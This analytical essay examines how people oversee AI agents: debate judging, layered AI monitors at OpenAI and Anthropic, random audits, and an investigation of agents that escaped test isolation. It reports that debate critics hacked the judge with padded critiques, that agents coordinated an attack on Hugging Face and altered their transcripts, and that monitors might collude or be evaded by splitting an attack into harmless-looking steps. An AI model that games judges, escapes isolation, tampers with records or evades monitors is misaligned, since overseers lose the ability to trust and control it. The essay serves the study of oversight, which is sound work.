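| 84% (human debaters, 2023) | 3 | 2 hours | 1% |
| 70.1% (COVID-19 claims) | 9 | 6 hours | 3% |
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | about 70 | about 47 hours | about 25% |

At 52%, the vote would take roughly 1,000 judges and 680 hours, far more than reading the whole tree. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, because people who read the whole tree would also make mistakes.

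Assuming that judges' errors are independent is too favorable to debate, since the judges all read the same arguments. In Carro and colleagues' data, single judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate. Simple majority voting in small groups raised that to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Running a fresh debate for each judge might help more, because the AIs could make different arguments each time.

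Judges' confidence could also indicate which verdicts need another look. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

### Unequal debaters

Even a good judge can decide wrongly when the honest debater overlooks its best argument. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of their judges' mistakes to this. Without those mistakes, accuracy might have been about 91% instead of 84%. AI debate has a similar weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the critic only adds to the judge's reading time.

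An honest critic can also be too weak for its opponent. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate protect the honest side against a stronger liar only if that side can produce or check the full argument.

A critic can also be too strong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early trials the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this. Debate training then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues expect that without such limits, training would usually teach debaters to exploit the judge.

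Short critiques suit a human judge too, since they take less time to read. But Kenton and colleagues warn that the length limit stops a critic from explaining a subtle fault properly. A team that allows longer critiques for difficult cases will spend more time judging each debate, and its judges will be more exposed to the padding that swayed people in the detective stories.

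## Letting AI monitors choose what people read: OpenAI's internal agents

AI companies use a simpler arrangement than debate to check their own agents. Another AI model, the monitor, reads the record of each run and flags anything suspicious, and people read some of what it flags. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that over five months it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and sent about 1,000 of them to people for review.

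*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) infers from those figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs reached a person. The share at Anthropic seems to be even smaller. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in every million transcripts overall. The two companies' shares are hard to compare because each company chooses its own measures.

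### The work that flags save

If the agents made 20 million runs and a person needed ten minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 3.3 million hours. A full-time employee works about 867 hours in five months, so the company would need about 3,800 readers to finish in that time. If people instead investigated 1,000 alerts and spent an hour on each, the work would take 1,000 hours, slightly more than one employee works in five months.

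In general, if the monitors pass on a share f of N runs and each alert takes a minutes, the human work is

W = fNa.

The monitors have to make f extremely small. If each flag took an hour to review, Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags would occupy 2,500 people, while the 50 that people read would occupy little more than one. So most of a first monitor's flags have to go through more AI filtering before anyone reads them.

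The number of runs is also likely to keep growing. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If reading a day of agent work took only a tenth of a day, reading all of it would take 57% of researchers' time.

### Four layers before a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes a system with four automated layers. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next three are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human responders come last and are meant to step in before an incident gets worse.

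The next table shows how such a sequence affects human work and delay. All its inputs are assumptions made for this example, except the 20 million runs and the reading times above. Each layer receives only the runs that the previous one passed on, and passes on 90% of the harmful ones. People spend an hour on each run a monitor sends them.

| People take over after | Runs they receive | Staff needed | Delay before they start | Harmful runs that reach them |
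|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 20,000,000 | 3,800 | none | 100% |
| Probes | 400,000 | 460 | almost none | 90% |
| Model reviewer | 20,000 | 23 | 5 minutes | 81% |
| Investigative agent | 2,000 | 2.3 | 25 minutes | 73% |
| Automated investigation | 1,000 | 1.2 | 85 minutes | 66% |

The first two layers save almost all the labour. The last layer saves about one person's work, but it delays every alert by an hour and misses another 7% of the harmful runs. A company that could afford a second reviewer would do better without the last layer.

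The last layer could be more useful if it gathered evidence without discarding any alerts. If this halved the time a person needed for each of the 2,000 alerts, people would again spend 1,000 hours on review, and 73% of the harmful runs would still reach a person, although the one-hour delay would remain.

The bound for a mixture of agents and reviewers, from the section on Kimi, also covers monitors if the company has enough computing power to run them all at once. Here W is the total time people spend on alerts, and the chain C includes every automated layer. Suppose 20 alerts enter the four layers together, monitoring takes 85 minutes, and each alert then takes one of five people an hour to review. Each person has four hours of work and C is 2 hours 25 minutes, so the team finishes between 4 hours and 6 hours 25 minutes after the start. It actually takes 5 hours 25 minutes, because nobody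 has anything to read for the first 85 minutes.

### Thirty minutes, and then a person

OpenAI said in March that it sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. That figure measures how quickly a case reaches people, but not how soon they open it or how long they take to reach a verdict.

Those later steps depend on who is at work. The 1,000 alerts need slightly more than one full-time person, but someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, so an alert on Friday evening might wait until Monday. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 full-time staff, and that person would be busy with alerts only 27% of the time. The average wait would then be about 23 minutes, by the formula for a single-person queue in the section on robots, if alerts arrive independently and review times vary in the same random way. With the 30 minutes before the wait and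 the hour of review after it, the verdict would come a little under two hours after the run. Answering quickly therefore takes about four times as many staff as reading the alerts does. A surge of alerts would cause longer waits, as in the San Francisco power cut.

An agent can do a lot of harm in two hours if people review its work only afterward. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can act sooner. OpenAI had suspended internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run so far, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue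 if the alarm was false.

The agent waits for the user only when the monitor flags something. If a run of 1,500 steps pauses twice, and the user takes 200 seconds to respond each time, as in the section on permission prompts, the agent loses less than seven minutes. With a prompt at every step, it would lose more than 80 hours.

Companies have a strong incentive to remove the remaining waits. Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so eliminating the wait would make them five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues note that each human step removed speeds up the process more than the one before. For example, if a process has ten equal steps in sequence, making one instantaneous saves a tenth of the time, but when only two slow steps are left, making one instantaneous saves half of the remaining time. They expect competition to push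 companies into handing over the last steps too. That pressure should mainly affect gates and pauses, since agents do not have to wait for people who read finished runs.

OpenAI tested the pausing monitor by repeating a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew how the model had gone wrong on those tasks, and the model did not always behave the same way the second time. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less and says it has tried to do so without weakening the safeguards. Any change that reduces alerts could increase misses, so OpenAI has to measure the misses again after each change.

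### Auditing the runs that nobody flagged

If the monitors miss a harmful run, nobody reviews it, and the bound on finishing time does not cover it. A team could therefore deal with every alert within two hours and still overlook most of the harm. Because missed runs limit how much harm reviewers can catch, somebody has to find out how many there are.

One way to test the monitors is to feed them known incidents or simulated attacks and count how many they catch. The count must include only cases that reach people, because a later layer can discard what an earlier one flagged. If each layer passes on 90% of the harmful runs it receives, as assumed, a test of the probes alone would give a catch rate of 90%, but only 66% of harmful runs would pass through all four layers and reach people. Such tests also cover only the kinds of fault that someone has already seen or thought of.

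Random audits don't have that limitation. People read a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged, and the share of harmful runs in the sample estimates the share among all unflagged runs. If the true share is q, the chance that n random runs include no harmful ones is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. This falls to 5% when qn is about 3. So if people read n runs and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that q is below 3/n.

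For 20 million runs at ten minutes each, that gives:

| Unflagged runs read, none harmful | Reading time | Staff for five months | Misses that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 0.6 | up to 20,000 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 hours | 12 | up to 1,000 |
| 600,000 | 100,000 hours | 115 | up to 100 |

A small audit can rule out a monitor that fails on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about rare misses. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 alerts were real. Even the largest audit in the table, with 115 people, would only show that the monitors had caught at least half of the harmful runs. The figures are also correct only if auditors recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise half, they have to read twice as many runs to reach the same conclusion. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved planted commands, suggests that auditors might recognise fewer than half.

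Auditing some runs more heavily than others keeps the review time manageable. If 1% of the runs, or 200,000, had access to something especially sensitive, reading 6,000 of them and finding no misses would rule out more than 100 misses in that group. This would take 1,000 hours, as long as investigating all the alerts. The other 19.8 million runs would need a separate sample that covers a smaller fraction of them.

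The sample must also include runs that the monitors don't cover. In March OpenAI said its monitors covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. If the remaining 0.1% of traffic was also about 0.1% of runs, then about 20,000 of every 20 million runs went unmonitored, 20 times the number that people reviewed.

OpenAI says its evaluations of the monitors include audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses. Outside testers have also found gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise on the system as it stood on and before July 21, which did not evaluate changes OpenAI was already making.

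### Equal accuracy, unequal review

When mistakes are common, a few hundred cases are enough to compare ways of choosing what people read. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical case, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then gives a verdict and a confidence level. An oversight policy then either accepts the verdict or sends the case to a clinician.

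The READY method looks for the cheapest policy that meets a chosen reliability target for the agent and the clinicians together. It then freezes the policy and tests it on cases that weren't used to choose it. Evaluating policies is easy when people review finished work, because the researchers can replay saved runs under each one. If people step in during a run, as with OpenAI's pausing monitor, their decisions change what the agent does next, so each policy needs new or simulated runs.

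Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. If each review takes 30 minutes, a thousand audits require 196 hours of clinicians' time with GPT-5.4 and 148 with Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen GPT-5.4, which needs about a third more review time. Presumably Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong.

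Both shares look high for a gain of three or four percentage points. Sending about 12% of GPT-5.4's cases at random to perfect reviewers would raise its average to 76%. Part of the difference is probably a safety margin, since the policy must be shown statistically to meet the target, and the sampling error would be about two and a half points even with all 750 cases. Reviewers' mistakes also matter, but Chatrath and colleagues assumed a success rate for reviewers rather than measuring it. If real clinicians became less careful after hundreds of cases, both systems might need more review or might not reach 76%.

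Such an average also counts every mistake equally. That may suit an audit of old records, but one destructive run by a coding agent can matter more than a thousand trivial errors, so READY includes an optional limit on the severity of failures.

### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

In March, OpenAI's main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models. One reader of OpenAI's account objected that a model that had begun to scheme might not report another copy of itself. Even an honest monitor might miss a mistake it would have made itself.

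A researcher who works on monitoring at OpenAI agreed that this was a concern and said the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He gave several reasons for using the strongest models anyway. Different monitors, including older models, check every run more than once. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen came from agents trying too hard to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it, and it had detected no real case of sabotage or scheming. Agents' written reasoning also seemed to be a good guide to their plans, so a monitor that read it should detect an agent preparing to evade detection.

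The second reason is weaker than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from the monitors themselves. Testing the monitor model beforehand isn't reliable either. Pistillo and colleagues say that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Using several monitors helps if they miss different harmful runs. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of harmful runs, and their misses are independent. If a run goes to a person when either monitor flags it, only the 1% of harmful runs that both miss will escape. The monitors can work at the same time, so they add no more time to the chain than the slower one takes, but people may have to review up to twice as many alerts. If a run goes to a person only when both monitors flag it, there are fewer alerts, but 19% of harmful runs escape.

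If a shared fault makes every available model overlook the same 5% of harmful runs, adding more monitors can't reduce the share missed below 5%. People who audit random runs could find some of these runs if they read the original record. Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts each week, after automated filtering and summarising by AI. An auditor who read only the summary could miss whatever the model that wrote it missed.

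OpenAI also offers misalignment monitoring to outside developers. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Requiring approval before every deletion of a live database works even when the monitor flags nothing, but a person still has to read each command.

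## Reading the records after an incident: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems.

People reviewed what the agents had done only after the harm had happened. OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11 to 13, its own alert to July 19, and the discovery of a link with Hugging Face to July 20. On July 29 it agreed to an outside investigation by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation started 18 days after the break-in began. The investigators published their findings on August 26, 46 days after the break-in began, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,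 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent.

If each transcript took an hour to read, reading them all would take 1,300 hours, or more than 430 for each of the three investigators. Assuming they worked ten hours a day, each had 60 hours on site. By the work law, they could have read at most 180 transcripts between them, or 14% of the total. Reading them all in that time would have taken 22 people.

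An hour is far too low, because many of the transcripts contained many millions of tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs 250 hours to read five million tokens. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 325,000 hours, or 156 years of full-time work. The messages were much shorter, but reading the roughly 63,000 that were not files would still have taken 175 hours at ten seconds each, nearly all the time the three people had.

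They therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each in about 16 minutes. Over the six days they used roughly $400,000 of free credits, or about $300 per transcript. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would have paid for 4,000 hours of human reading, enough for only 16 transcripts of that length.

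### What the AI did and how people checked it

The investigators read many of the messages themselves. They also read parts of many transcripts, usually parts that an AI had picked out. For most other questions they relied on AI analysis, which they checked to very different degrees.

| Question | What the AI did | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover most of the activity? | Searched for the authors of 100 random messages | OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of the test with a larger sample |
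| When did each action happen? | Estimated times from clock readings in the transcripts | Tested about 139,000 estimates against known times, and got exact times for 20 actions from OpenAI |
| Which agents behaved in certain ways? | Searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour | Spot-checked some results |
| Which project did each message belong to? | Sorted messages into 56 categories | Merged two broad groups that the AI often confused |
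| Why did 100 of the agents join the attack? | Labelled their apparent motives | Had no time for a detailed check |

The time estimates had a median error of about 12 seconds in the test. But the test mostly covered stretches of transcript with many clock readings, and one estimate was off by about nine hours.

In the completeness test, the AI found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and probably the right agent for another six. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the messages. The share may be that high, but with one failure in a random sample of 100, the test shows only that it is at least about 95%, at 95% confidence. The set was also missing small parts of many transcripts, so it contained a little over 90% of the activity.

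Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places, so the investigators also had to check the record itself.

The AI's mistakes were sometimes hard to notice. While preparing an early chart, one analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody realised for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors.

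GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to check, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

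More human checking would have taken a lot of time. Suppose people checked 30 random labels for each of the 12 kinds of behaviour and found no mistakes. By the rule for random audits in the section on monitors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of each set of labels were wrong. At 20 minutes a label, this would take 120 hours, two thirds of the time the three people had on site.

The analysis agents' conclusions alone ran to well over a thousand pages, and reading a thousand pages at three minutes each takes 50 hours. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators didn't have time to absorb much of the final analysis. Greenblatt, who did most of the work on the transcripts, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".

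These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A text search for the message board's address found 1,196 transcripts, so the figure of about 1,200 agents hardly depends on an AI's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers came from an AI classifier and is less certain. Claims about what the agents wanted, or how often they meant to deceive people, are the least certain.

### Waiting for the next set of records

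The amount of reading explains why the investigators needed AI, but not why the investigation took four weeks. Reviewers can read records in any order after an incident, but OpenAI first had to find and copy the records, and the investigators had to work out which ones to ask for.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | A clear account of how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and time to study the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day |
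| August 5–6 | About 285 | Most of the agents behind the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Small parts of many transcripts |

After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they proposed collecting a broader set of records, but offered to continue with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records because assembling the full set would have taken much longer.

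During the August 5 visit, the investigators started tracing messages to their authors. In a random sample, they found 15 messages about the attack but could match only three to transcripts in their set. They submitted a new draft on August 7 and said that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a larger set. They needed the full set of messages to find this gap, and the last visit depended on that finding.

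The investigators also had to pass drafts back and forth with OpenAI, because it could remove non-public information from the report. They waited for its comments from the night of August 7 until August 12, and again from the night of August 21 until the evening of August 24. Together, the waits were longer than the six days on site, although OpenAI was also gathering data and checking results during the first.

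More readers would therefore not have brought the report out much sooner. Doubling the team would have saved three of the 28 days if it had halved the time on site. Even if the reading had taken no time, 22 days of writing, waiting and editing would have remained. But the visits had fixed lengths, so extra people would have read more rather than finished earlier.

Better records might have saved more time. If the complete set had been ready on July 29, the investigators could have worked for six days in a row. Adding the ten days between the last visit and publication gives 16 days instead of 28. That estimate is optimistic, since OpenAI was still investigating too and might not have known what to collect. But before an incident, a company can build a quick way to retrieve every transcript that mentions a particular system, and it can store the exact time of each action. OpenAI could not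 reconstruct those times within the limits it had, so the investigators spent part of two visits estimating them.

### Messages that link the transcripts

Splitting the transcripts among separate readers would have caused another problem, because the agents' messages connected one transcript to another. The name PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages and in the agents' reasoning, and the investigators first thought it meant a phase of one of the agents' large projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work.

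While that agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts might see an assignment without learning where it came from or what it was for.

A set of transcripts that leaves out some agents loses an even larger share of the links between them. If it covers a random share c of the agents, it includes both the sender and the receiver for only about c² of the messages between two agents. That is 9% of the messages if it covers 30% of the agents, and about 90% if it covers 95%. For a chain of orders through four agents, it includes all four in about c⁴ of cases, which is less than 1% with 30% of the agents and about 81% with 95%. These figures only illustrate the problem,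 because OpenAI did not choose the early transcripts at random and its 30% was a share of messages, not of agents.

A team can lose the same links by dividing a complete set of transcripts among several people. If three people each take a random third, two thirds of the messages between agents will connect transcripts read by different people. With 22 people, the share is 95%.

Wijk and colleagues counted nearly 25,000 messages addressed to or from a named agent, and suspected the true number was much higher. Suppose each message that linked records assigned to different readers took someone a minute to follow up. With 22 readers, this would add almost 400 hours to the assumed 1,300, so each person would need 77 hours instead of 59. The team would need 29 people to finish within 60 hours each.

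Giving one person all the agents on the same project would leave fewer links between transcripts read by different people, but someone first has to find out which agents worked together. Late in the last visit, when most of their time on site had gone, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and then match the messages written with those read. This let them order events across transcripts, using Lamport's rule for messages, and sort the messages by project.

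Some links led outside the investigation. OpenAI had limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The limit reduced the work, but agents had been using similar message boards during training since May. The investigators could describe how these agents cooperated, but their remit did not cover how training had produced that behaviour.

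A search for unknown incidents is easier to divide than an investigation of a known one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search by Anthropic that found four incidents of its models reaching the open internet during tests. If a classifier judges each transcript separately, adding computers shortens the search until it takes only as long as judging the longest transcript. Such a search would probably have found many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task. But if each agent did only a small, harmless-looking part of an attack, a search that never compared transcripts could miss the attack.
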